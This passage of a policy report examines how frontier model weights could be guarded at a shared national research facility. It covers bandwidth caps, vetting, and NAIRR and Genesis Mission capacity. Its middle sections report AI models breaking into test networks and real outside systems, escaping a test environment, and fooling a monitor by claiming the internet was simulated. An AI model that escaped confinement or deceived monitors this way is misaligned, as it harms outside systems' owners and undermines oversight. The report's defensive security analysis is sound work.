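In one company with a few secure offices, this is expensive but possible. If twenty performers each had their own Red Zone, they would need at least 40 people at the highest level to keep two in every room, and more to cover shifts and holidays. The tier meant for custodians of the weights would consist largely of escorts. The escorts wouldn't need permission to handle weights, but they would be able to walk into the rooms, and some of RAND's experts wanted access limited to a few tens of people. If several performers shared each room, with a few rooms spread across regions, they would need fewer escorts.

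### A cap that software can't lift

The most distinctive part of the design is a limit on how fast data can leave a weight enclave. Hardware enforces it, so it still holds if an attacker has taken over every computer inside and no alarm has gone off. If a file has S bytes and the connection carries at most B bits per second, copying the file takes at least:

8 × S / B seconds

One terabyte takes 2.2 hours to transfer out at 1 gigabit per second, an ordinary office network speed, and about 93 days at 1 megabit per second. The draft tells organisations to choose their own limit on the transfer rate, one that makes theft infeasible "within acceptable time scales", given the size of their model and the attackers they expect.

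The next table shows how different caps would affect 100 researchers who share the connection equally. The fourth column is calculated for a model with 10,000 activations per layer at two bytes each, or 20 kilobytes per token. The last column covers the raw activations from the experiment on 2,000 sentences.

| Cap | Time to copy 1 terabyte | Each researcher's share | One token, one layer | The 27-gigabyte experiment |
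| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 gigabit/s | 2.2 hours | 1.25 megabytes/s | 0.016 seconds | 6 hours |
| 100 megabits/s | 22 hours | 125 kilobytes/s | 0.16 seconds | 2.5 days |
| 10 megabits/s | 9.3 days | 12.5 kilobytes/s | 1.6 seconds | 25 days |
| 1 megabit/s | 93 days | 1.25 kilobytes/s | 16 seconds | 8 months |
| 100 kilobits/s | 2.5 years | 125 bytes/s | 2.7 minutes | 6.8 years |

A cap of 1 megabit per second gives each researcher about 1,250 characters of text a second, far more than anyone can read, so it would hardly affect someone who studies only the model's answers. But it would severely limit anyone who wants to take raw activations out, since exporting one layer's activations for a 20-token sentence takes more than five minutes.

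AI agents use much more text than people do. At four bytes per token, 1 megabit per second carries about 31,000 tokens a second, enough for roughly 300 agents that each write 100 tokens a second. A company that automates its research might want many thousands of agents. The draft therefore suggests removing the model's private reasoning before its answers leave the enclave, or sending out only an experiment plan, which a less capable model outside could carry out.

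The 93 days are a minimum for a thief who takes over the whole connection. One who stayed within a single researcher's share would need about 25 years, but software would probably enforce these shares, and the attacker may control that software by then, so an operator should rely only on the shorter figure. If researchers normally fill 90% of the connection, a thief has to either slow them down, which somebody should notice, or use only the remaining 10%, which would take two and a half years.

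Whether 93 days is long enough depends on how soon the operator would discover the theft and how quickly the model loses its value. GPT-5 came out 113 days after o3, so a thief who started copying o3 on its release day would have finished about three weeks before GPT-5's release. A thief inside the enclave could also round the weights to shrink the file before copying it. Halving the bytes per parameter halves the copying time, so the calculation should use the smallest version still worth stealing.

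The cap works only if the model is much larger than the results researchers need, as the draft acknowledges. A 5-terabyte model would allow a cap of 5 megabits per second with the same 93 days of protection. An 8-billion-parameter model at two bytes per parameter takes up 16 gigabytes, which could be copied out in a day and a half at 1 megabit per second, so a model that small needs other protection.

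Under the draft standard, data that gets past the cap is still inside an air-gapped network in a guarded building. This second barrier matters for distillation because, at 1 megabit per second, a billion tokens could leave the weight enclave in about nine hours. A facility that copied the cap but allowed logins over the internet would lose that barrier.

### A day's work in the Red Zone

The draft forbids interactive coding in weight enclaves. Researchers usually explore a model by running a line of code, looking at the result and writing the next line. In an enclave, they would have to write a whole program, wait for someone to test and sign it, and then run it. The draft sets no deadline for the testing and signing. Agreeing on the program took up most of OpenMined's 2024 trial, and checks designed to stop a foreign intelligence service would presumably take longer.

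If the team with 2,000 sentences exported only its finished detector, the transfer would take about 23 seconds at 1.25 kilobytes per second, compared with eight months for the raw activations. But every follow-up question would need another signed program, and waiting for approval would slow this team far more than the cap would.

The wider SL5 Network has looser rules. Researchers can run lower-risk models there, along with code that hasn't passed full human review, as long as the code runs in confined machines with limited privileges. The team could develop its detector on a lower-risk model in an afternoon and submit the program for signing only when it worked. The team could also send prompts to the guarded model through an interface. This is a reasonable compromise for research that starts with a clear plan, but anyone who wants to read or change the guarded model's activations must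 still go through the slow signing process.

Training one model at several sites may become impossible, because the sites have to keep exchanging updates that can be as large as the model. For a trillion parameters at one byte each, a single exchange at 1 megabit per second would take 93 days. The draft mentions a daily exchange of drives as a speculative option for one kind of training. This limit would affect a developer more than a research programme, because most outside projects can run at one site.

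The limits on where researchers can work are a bigger obstacle for a shared facility. Any computer that can reach protected information over the network has to be in a Red Zone, so a professor couldn't log in from an ordinary university office. The Census Bureau, by comparison, now lets some economists work from an approved space at home. A university could build its own Red Zone, but would need the shielded room, the interlocking doors, the encryption devices and the escorts. For many groups it would be cheaper to send a student to live near the facility.

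### What the companies report

OpenAI described its security in *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024). Its research computers ran in Microsoft's Azure cloud and could send data only to internet addresses on an approved list. Several people had to approve access to storage that contained sensitive weights, and the permission expired after a set time. OpenAI also thought research sometimes required exceptions, with other safeguards to compensate. That account is two and a half years old and may not describe OpenAI's security now.

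In a more recent statement, published before it released its Astra models, OpenAI said it had scaled up testing of its safeguards and security controls because it could not rule out that Astra had reached the company's "Critical" level of hacking ability.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 31, 2026) reports that the company had set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default and had reduced the number of people and programs with standing access to systems that contain weights or customer data. In early April it had made security a company-wide priority, ahead of research where necessary, and it temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. It wrote that its exposure had been "growing faster than our defenses".

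Both companies control where data can go, but that doesn't limit how much can leave. Without a cap, a thief who takes over an approved destination, or the software that enforces the list of approved destinations, can send data out at the connection's full speed. At 1 gigabit per second, a terabyte takes under three hours. Neither OpenAI's 2024 account nor Anthropic's August statement gives a figure for an outbound cap. Publishing one would help an attacker plan, so the lack of a figure is only weak evidence that no cap exists.

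Approved lists and default blocking also imply that some outside connections remain. This is much less isolation than the draft's air gap, though an air gap would be hard to combine with selling access to models over the internet.

### Twelve runs, twelve break-ins

The draft appeared before AI models had shown that they could break into a well-defended network by themselves. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network simulated by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). According to AISI, it succeeded in three of ten attempts.

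Eight months later, AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two OpenAI models had beaten Zero Energy, its hardest simulated network, in every completed run. The network had stronger security controls and no planted way in. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that the purpose was to see whether a model could find its own route through a company network whose design had passed a security review.

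| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

These figures come from *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026), which also reports that the network took five months to design, build and secure. AISI's chief executive had expected it to hold out for much longer.

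The models had some advantages that a real attacker might lack. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching, that a setup error gave the model a head start, and that AISI had switched off the safeguards that apply to public users. Zero Energy was also an ordinary company network, without the draft's air gap or signed code, so the result doesn't show that a model could break into an SL5 facility.

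The test counts much more strongly against giving every performer a copy. Few university departments have a network as well defended as Zero Energy. If cheap attacks of this kind raised each performer's yearly chance of theft from the earlier 2% to 20%, twenty copies would have a 99% chance of at least one theft in a year. A facility that accepts logins from those same departments would also be at risk, because intruders could take over researchers' accounts. The rule against connecting from ordinary offices therefore looks more reasonable than it did in March.

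Attackers may soon have similar tools without safeguards. In AISI's internal tests in 2025, open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the best closed ones at hacking, and AISI later found a narrower gap. If a lag of 6 to 10 months held for GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out in November 2026, anyone could download an equally capable model between May and September 2027, before the draft's target date. AISI cautions that its results don't predict whether open models will match the most recent jumps in capability.

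The test also supports choosing a hardware cap over purely software defences. A model that does original security research may find a flaw in almost any program, but it can't send data through a connection faster than the hardware allows.

### Offline on paper

Four of Anthropic's models broke into real outside systems during cyber evaluations built by a single external partner. Anthropic analysed the incidents in September 2026. According to their prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes the error to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the partner.

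Neither of them knew about the error until Anthropic reviewed its records in July, according to the company's first report, which covered 141,006 test runs. That review missed a January incident, which Anthropic found in August. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

The weights stayed in place, and Anthropic says its internal security did not contribute to the incidents. The failure was in a test environment that was run by an outside organisation and connected to Anthropic's model. A programme with twenty performers could have twenty such environments. If the facility hosted the test environments alongside the model, one operator would be responsible for checking the connections.

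The draft prohibits outside connections, but someone still has to check for them. Following a NIST catalogue of security controls, it calls for regular tests of whether data can get out, but lets each organisation decide how often to run them. Anthropic now asks its partners to verify the configuration before every evaluation. Partners should also have the model try to escape under close supervision before the real runs begin. Both would be sensible additions to the draft.

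The outbound cap would not have prevented these incidents, because the commands for breaking into a computer are short enough to send easily at 1 megabit per second. The cap protects the weights from theft, but protecting people outside from the model depends on the air gap.

Even a correctly closed test environment can fail, as one did when the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face's systems escaped through a previously unknown flaw. The draft lets experiments written by AI models run without full review on confined machines in the wider network. Some of these may be virtual machines, which are separated from each other only by software. A model that escaped from one could reach other parts of the SL5 Network, though not the internet if the air gap held. Separate physical machines would be safer but cost more.

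The draft treats a misbehaving model as a kind of insider threat. It argues that defences against state attackers also cover much of this danger, and it leaves measures specific to misaligned AI to later versions. That gap seems more serious now than it did in March. Anthropic's risk report on Mythos Preview warned that the model's hacking skill made it better at working around restrictions. In the September analysis, one type of monitor would have missed the worst incident because it accepted the model's written reasoning that the real internet was a simulation.

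### What the drafters have not settled

Thiergart and colleagues doubt that a private company can vet its staff well enough against the attacker they describe. A company can ask for a detailed personal history modelled on the government's form, but it can check the answers only against sources that private employers may legally use. The researchers therefore raise the possibility of classified contracts, shared intelligence or new legal powers. They also ask whether privacy laws in California and Illinois would allow the necessary monitoring, and how to screen foreign citizens to the same standard.

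*A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, a proposal from the Washington think tank Institute for Progress, favours a national effort to reach SL5. A government host would solve part of the vetting problem, since it can already grant clearances. Requiring clearances would disadvantage foreign researchers, who make up a large part of the field and often can't get them.

The draft would also let company security chiefs certify their own buildings, and it raises the question of whether this gives as much assurance as government accreditation. For a shared facility it probably doesn't, because a developer that places its weights in someone else's building will want an inspector who doesn't work for the host.

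An attacker could hide instructions or poisoned examples in data that staff bring into the facility, and the model might act on them. The draft standard requires staff to hold all outside data in a separate staging area until it passes automated screening, with people reviewing at least a sample of what the software flags. It states that the best available screening doesn't stop sophisticated attackers, and it doesn't assume that research will fix this in time.

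Screening would be especially troublesome for safety researchers. The draft lists jailbreak attempts and adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model fail, among the content to block, but researchers need these inputs to test a model's safeguards. A facility for such research would need reviewers who can knowingly approve dangerous prompts, and a way to keep those prompts from reaching any model except the one under test.

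The last of the draft's three main questions is whether long-distance links can be made safe from a capable state, even with several encryption devices in a row. If they can't, training across sites would depend on couriers, and remote offices would be in doubt because they use the same kind of link. The draft also requires all traffic from a weight enclave that leaves a Red Zone to run through hardened, alarmed conduit, which is practical between neighbouring buildings but hard to imagine between a data centre and a university a thousand miles away. If the final standard treats long-distance links as unsafe, every researcher who wants to use the guarded model will have to travel to it, as economists had to travel to the Census Bureau's headquarters in 1982.

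## The NAIRR and the Genesis Mission

A university that can't afford its own secure room might hope the government would provide one. The US government already shares computers among hundreds of research groups through two large programmes. The National Science Foundation (NSF) leads the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), which gives researchers free computing time, data and software for AI. The Department of Energy leads the Genesis Mission, which uses AI to speed up scientific research. Both have computers, users and a procedure for choosing projects, so adding a guarded frontier model to one of them might be quicker than founding a new institution.

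### The plan and what became of it

In 2020, Congress ordered a plan for the NAIRR, and the NAIRR Task Force, a group of twelve experts, finished it in January 2023. *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem* put the cost at $2.6 billion over six years. Most of the money, $2.25 billion, would pay for computers, data and other resources, with a new $750 million round every two years to keep the machines current. An independent operator would coordinate the NAIRR for another $55–65 million a year, while universities, national laboratories and companies would run the hardware.

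The task force divided the system into two zones. NAIRR-Open would be for ordinary research, with a single login. NAIRR-Secure would be one or more guarded systems for legally protected data, such as health records. Security would follow the "Five Safes", a framework with separate checks on projects, people, settings, data and outputs. A facility for weights could use much the same framework, since it also has to approve projects and check outputs. The task force wanted at least one supercomputer that could train a trillion-parameter model, but it expected researchers to make most of what they built there freely available.

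The government started with a much smaller pilot, which NSF opened in January 2024 with other agencies and with companies that donated computing time, credits or software. On September 1, 2026, *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) announced that the San Diego Supercomputer Center would set up and run a long-term operations centre, in collaboration with the Texas Advanced Computing Center, for $35 million over five years. The centre will build a national portal, coordinate the organisations that supply resources, support and train users, and take over suitable parts of the pilot's work.

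The centre's budget is $7 million a year, compared with the $55–65 million that the task force wanted for the operator. NSF's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025), the call for proposals for the centre, rules out using the money to buy or run the computers that researchers use, or to hold competitions for new resources. The centre therefore can't host a model itself. It can set security requirements for users and suppliers, which would be essential if a supplier ever hosted a model. NSF gives the centre a year to replace the pilot's website and two years to finish taking over operations, so it will probably be busy with that until autumn 2028.

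### Applying for time

*Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team applies for resources. The team submits a proposal of up to three pages, and at least two people review it in a round held roughly once a month. A committee then matches the successful proposals to machines or services. Applicants hear back within three months, and setup on the machine takes another one to three weeks. A team that only wants to test its software can request a small start-up allocation and get an answer within two weeks.

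This is faster than the five or six months economists can expect to wait for census records, partly because the pilot's general requirements don't include a background check. Users have to work through an eligible organisation in the United States and apply from an institutional email address. Only a few resources require US citizenship. The pilot doesn't pay for the research itself, so a team needs its own money for salaries.

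Every organisation that supplies resources, including companies, has a representative on the matching committee. Applicants who want only government resources can ask to keep their proposals hidden from the non-government representatives. That option would suit a team that planned to look for faults in a company's model, unless it needed the company's credits for the work.

*Overview of NSF's Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure* (Antypas, 2025) reports that the pilot had received more than 600 requests and approved 350 projects by April 2025. That is at most 58% of requests, though reviewers were presumably still considering some of the rest. In September 2026 NSF put the total at over 800 research projects, and Bruch counted about 900 research teams and educators.

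Demand for computing far exceeds supply. OpenMined's *One Year In* reports that researchers asked for nearly 100 million GPU-hours in about the first year (one GPU-hour is an hour on one graphics processor, the kind of chip that runs most AI models). The government-funded machines that Dahan and colleagues list have 1,360 of Nvidia's H100-generation processors, which could supply about 12 million GPU-hours a year running nonstop. Including older chips, the machines have about 3,500 processors and could supply about 30 million hours, but other research programmes use some of the same machines. Donations help a little. The cloud company Voltage Park gave one million H100 hours, according to NSF, but in January 2026 the offers from Amazon, Google and Nvidia's cloud service were all paused.

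### Health records at Oak Ridge

The secure zone exists in a modest form called NAIRR Secure, led by the Department of Energy and the National Institutes of Health. The department's *DOE Advancing Safe and Secure AI Research Infrastructure* (2024) announced that it would keep Summit, an ageing supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, running until October 2024 to support the zone. Researchers on Summit would also have access to CITADEL, a joint framework of Oak Ridge and the Department of Veterans Affairs for moving and analysing veterans' health records securely.

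Cancer research shows why people want such a system. Pathologists' reports on tumours describe identifiable patients, so a hospital can't simply send thousands of them to a university. According to OpenMined, Oak Ridge researchers presented a project at the pilot's first annual meeting that used NAIRR Secure to develop AI models that write cancer reports automatically. They addressed the privacy problem partly with synthetic data. Usually, a model learns the patterns of real records inside the protected system and then writes invented ones, which people outside can study. The invented records still need checking for real patients' details that the model has memorised.

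NAIRR Secure seems to have no application portal of its own. The Department of Energy's *DOE is Enabling Artificial Intelligence Research Infrastructure, Development, and Use* directs people to the pilot's ordinary portal. Applicants must mention in their proposals any health information, export-controlled code or other restricted material. The rules then depend on the machine, because privacy and security measures differ between suppliers, according to the NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions*. A team that wants to use someone else's records presumably also needs the owner's permission. The task force had intended researchers to go through each dataset's existing approval process, which for census records would bring back most of the delay.

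NSF still describes NAIRR Secure as "exploring" secure infrastructure for data with controlled access. A cancer researcher using such infrastructure brings a model to confidential records and hopes to leave with a better model. A weights facility has to keep the model itself from leaving, while letting researchers put questions to it. An output check that looks for patients' names would miss a piece of a weights file. Rules for health data also guard mainly against carelessness and ordinary crime, rather than against an intelligence service that can work for years to get in.

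The zone could still be a useful starting point, because its staff already have to separate users from the material they are working on. Antypas listed demand for secure AI resources among the lessons of the pilot's first year, so the zone may also grow.

### The Genesis Mission

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025. Nextgov's *White House launches Genesis Mission to spur AI with federal assets* describes its centrepiece, the American Science and Security Platform, which will combine supercomputers, federal data, AI models and experimental tools. Participating agencies may work with companies and universities.

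In 2026 the Department of Energy launched the American Science Cloud, a shared platform that connects models, datasets and supercomputers across its national laboratories. GovCIO Media's *More Agencies Join Genesis Mission to Further AI-Enabled Research* (2026) reports that the first funding round gives 342 organisations access, including laboratories, universities and companies. More than 15 agencies have joined, and their research investments total roughly $5 billion. The department and its laboratories lead 87 projects.

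The Department of Energy's April 2026 factsheet *Genesis Mission Infrastructure Team* describes a plan much closer to a shared facility for frontier models than anything in the NAIRR. The team plans to host "frontier-scale" reasoning models for use across the department's laboratories, and to develop a way to train models with up to a trillion parameters. The platform is meant to work in open, restricted and classified environments. The team also explicitly promises to secure models as well as data at each classification level.

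One target in the factsheet, serving "trillions of tokens per minute" to the department's scientists, is hard to take literally. The department's laboratories have about 15,000 scientists, so even one trillion tokens per minute would be 67 million per scientist, the length of several hundred novels. AI agents could account for some of that, but at 100 tokens a second each, it would take about 167 million agents to generate a trillion tokens per minute, and the factsheet mentions sustaining hundreds. The figure may be a mistake.

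Even a billion tokens a minute would be difficult to combine with strong protection for the weights, because it is more than 500 times what a cap of 1 megabit per second would let out. The platform could keep such a cap only if most of the text stayed inside, for example because the agents reading it ran next to the model. A scientist would then receive a short report at the end of a long job. That might work well for finding a new alloy, but less well for understanding why the model proposed it.

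### Where the closed models run

NAIRR researchers reach closed models through the companies' services. NSF lists what each partner committed during the pilot phase. Anthropic offered ten climate researchers access to Claude through its API. OpenAI offered up to $1 million in credits for research on AI safety, evaluations and societal impacts, plus up to $250,000 for historically Black colleges and other minority-serving institutions. Microsoft's $20 million in cloud credits included access to OpenAI models on its Azure service. Meta offered to collaborate on research with its Llama models, which anyone can download.

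In January 2026, Dahan and colleagues still listed Anthropic and OpenAI as suppliers of model services. Each company keeps its weights, so these donations create no new copy to steal. They mostly provide black-box access.

Michael and Middelkoop (2025), in *Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot*, show applicants a sample proposal that they rate excellent. It asks for $16,000 of GPT-4o tokens, enough to answer the public's questions on a data website for a year. OpenAI's $1 million would pay for about 60 projects of this size.

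Neither the Department of Energy's factsheet nor GovCIO Media names the models on the Genesis platform, so it's unclear which are closed and whether the department holds their weights. It could hold some, as it does on Venado, but most of the people at the 342 organisations presumably lack the clearances that Venado's users have.

One arrangement in the NAIRR pilot might lead to deeper access without moving any weights. In its "deep partnerships", selected companies work closely with a research team and offer it things outside the general catalogue. A developer could use one to let a few academics read a closed model's activations on the developer's own servers. The developer would choose the academics, or at least have a say in the choice.

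### How much computing a guarded model needs

Kimi K3 again stands in for a closed model. Its file needs at least 20 H100 processors, and 32 would leave some room for users' experiments. The table below compares four kinds of work with the pilot's 1,360 newest processors.

| Work | Rough need | Share of the pilot's newest processors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The experiment on 2,000 sentences, with the model already loaded | Under 3 GPU-hours, if it takes five minutes | Negligible |
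| Keeping the model loaded for a year | 280,000 GPU-hours | 2.4% of a year's supply |
| Fine-tuning all the weights | 45 terabytes of fast memory, or 560 H100s at once | Most of the largest machine, which has 608 |
| Training a trillion-parameter model from nothing | 83 million GPU-hours | Seven years of everything |

The third row assumes a common training method that uses about 16 bytes of memory per parameter. The last row assumes 20 trillion tokens of text, chips that run at a realistic 40% of their top speed, and a model that uses every parameter for every token. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, so training them takes far less computation.

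A facility that receives a finished model can skip the work in the last row, and most outside teams could avoid the work in the third by training small add-ons instead. The remaining work takes little compute. Another of Michael and Middelkoop's sample requests, for a project that trains its own models, is for 50,000 GPU-hours, which would keep the guarded model running for 65 days. Voltage Park's donation would have kept it running for three and a half years.

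The Department of Energy gives single projects more than that. OLCF (2026), which runs the department's supercomputers at Oak Ridge, reports that one physics project was awarded 470,000 node-hours on its Frontier machine for 2026. Each node has four graphics processors, so the award comes to about 1.9 million GPU-hours. The chips are a different make, but counting hours alone, that would be enough to host the model for more than six years.

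Much of the saving comes from sharing. If twenty teams each loaded their own copy, they would need 640 processors, most of which would sit idle while people read their results. These figures leave out the cost of security. The 32 processors would have to move from the common pool to a guarded room with its own network and staff. Guards and security engineers would probably cost much more than the processors.

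### Hundreds of accounts

The earlier comparison between one facility and many copies used twenty performers. National programmes are much bigger, and each additional account is another way in. With the same invented rates (a 3% yearly chance of a break-in at the facility and 0.1% through each performer's account), the risk grows like this:

| Performers with accounts | At least one theft in a year |
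| --- | --- |
| 20 | 4.9% |
| 342, the organisations in the first Genesis round | 31% |
| 900, the teams and educators in the NAIRR pilot | 61% |

Handing out 342 copies would still be far worse, with a 99.9% chance of theft. But almost all of the shared facility's risk now comes through its users, and strengthening the facility itself would reduce that risk very little. To bring the total for 342 organisations back to 5%, the operator would have to cut the risk from each account to about 0.006%, a sixteenth of the assumed figure.

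The obvious remedy is to open the guarded model to a few dozen teams and leave everyone else with the companies' ordinary services, since not every organisation would need it. Another is to give most users a fixed menu of commands whose answers are too short to leak the weights, and reserve deeper access for a few. Either would disappoint people who see the NAIRR as a way to spread access widely. According to OpenMined, 69% of the pilot's early requests came from the most research-intensive universities, and participants at the annual meeting wanted more help for the others. A strict selection process would probably favour the big universities again, because they have the staff to handle it.

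### What a developer would want settled

NSF's call for the operations centre and the Department of Energy's factsheet contain no terms on which a company would hand over closed weights. David Bau sketched such terms most fully for the National Deep Inference Fabric, including contracts, a host that does not compete with the company, and a limit on outgoing data. Antypas presented that project as a way to study "trillion-parameter" models, but a year later the largest model on its home page was less than half that size. The Federation of American Scientists has proposed high-security computing for CAISI that would serve government testers first.

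A developer would have to agree first, and it is hard to see why it would. All company contributions to the NAIRR are voluntary, and API credits are easy to give because the company keeps control of its model. OpenAI gave up that control at Los Alamos for work on nuclear secrets, but a professor whose experiment uses 2,000 harmless sentences can't offer the same reason.

A company might be more willing to lend a model that it has retired, since the theft of an old model would harm it less. But open models are only some months behind closed ones, so by the time a company was comfortable lending a model, researchers might be able to download one that was just as capable. The retired model would then mainly interest people who wanted to know how that company's training had shaped it. This is worthwhile safety research, but it would be a small part of what a national facility is for.

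Liability is another obstacle. A leading model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, and the operations centre's whole award is $35 million. A university couldn't compensate a developer for a theft, let alone pay for any harm the thieves did with the model. The federal government could take on the risk, as it has for its nuclear contractors since the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Congress would have to approve that, and would probably want a say in the security.

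Some of the NAIRR's rules would also have to change. Projects must make their research products openly available. A fine-tuned version of a closed model is a research product, and so is a large collection of the model's answers, which a competitor could use for distillation. The pilot also publishes each project leader's name, institution and allotted resources, and an attacker could use this to choose whose password to steal. Exempting one resource from these rules would be simple enough, but improving the vetting would take longer. An institutional email address proves very little, and proper checks would add months to a procedure that now takes less than four months.

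Security is the largest gap. NSF's computing programmes support over 20,000 researchers and students, according to Antypas, and their machines are designed to let people log in from anywhere and run their own code. Bringing such a machine up to RAND's SL4 would be very difficult, and SL5 would rule out remote logins. NSF is also paying about $457 million for a new leadership-class computing facility, due in the 2027 fiscal year, but the facility will be spread over five sites and is meant for open science.

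The Department of Energy is the more plausible host because it already runs closed networks, employs cleared staff and has once received a company's model weights. A small restricted system at one of its civilian laboratories, open to a few dozen approved teams, would have fewer users than the NAIRR and would be kept apart from the nuclear secrets at Los Alamos. However, the Genesis Mission mainly offers AI to researchers studying fusion, materials or disease. To support research on the model itself, the department would have to count that work as one of its scientific challenges and accept that some researchers would publish unfavorable findings about a partner's product.
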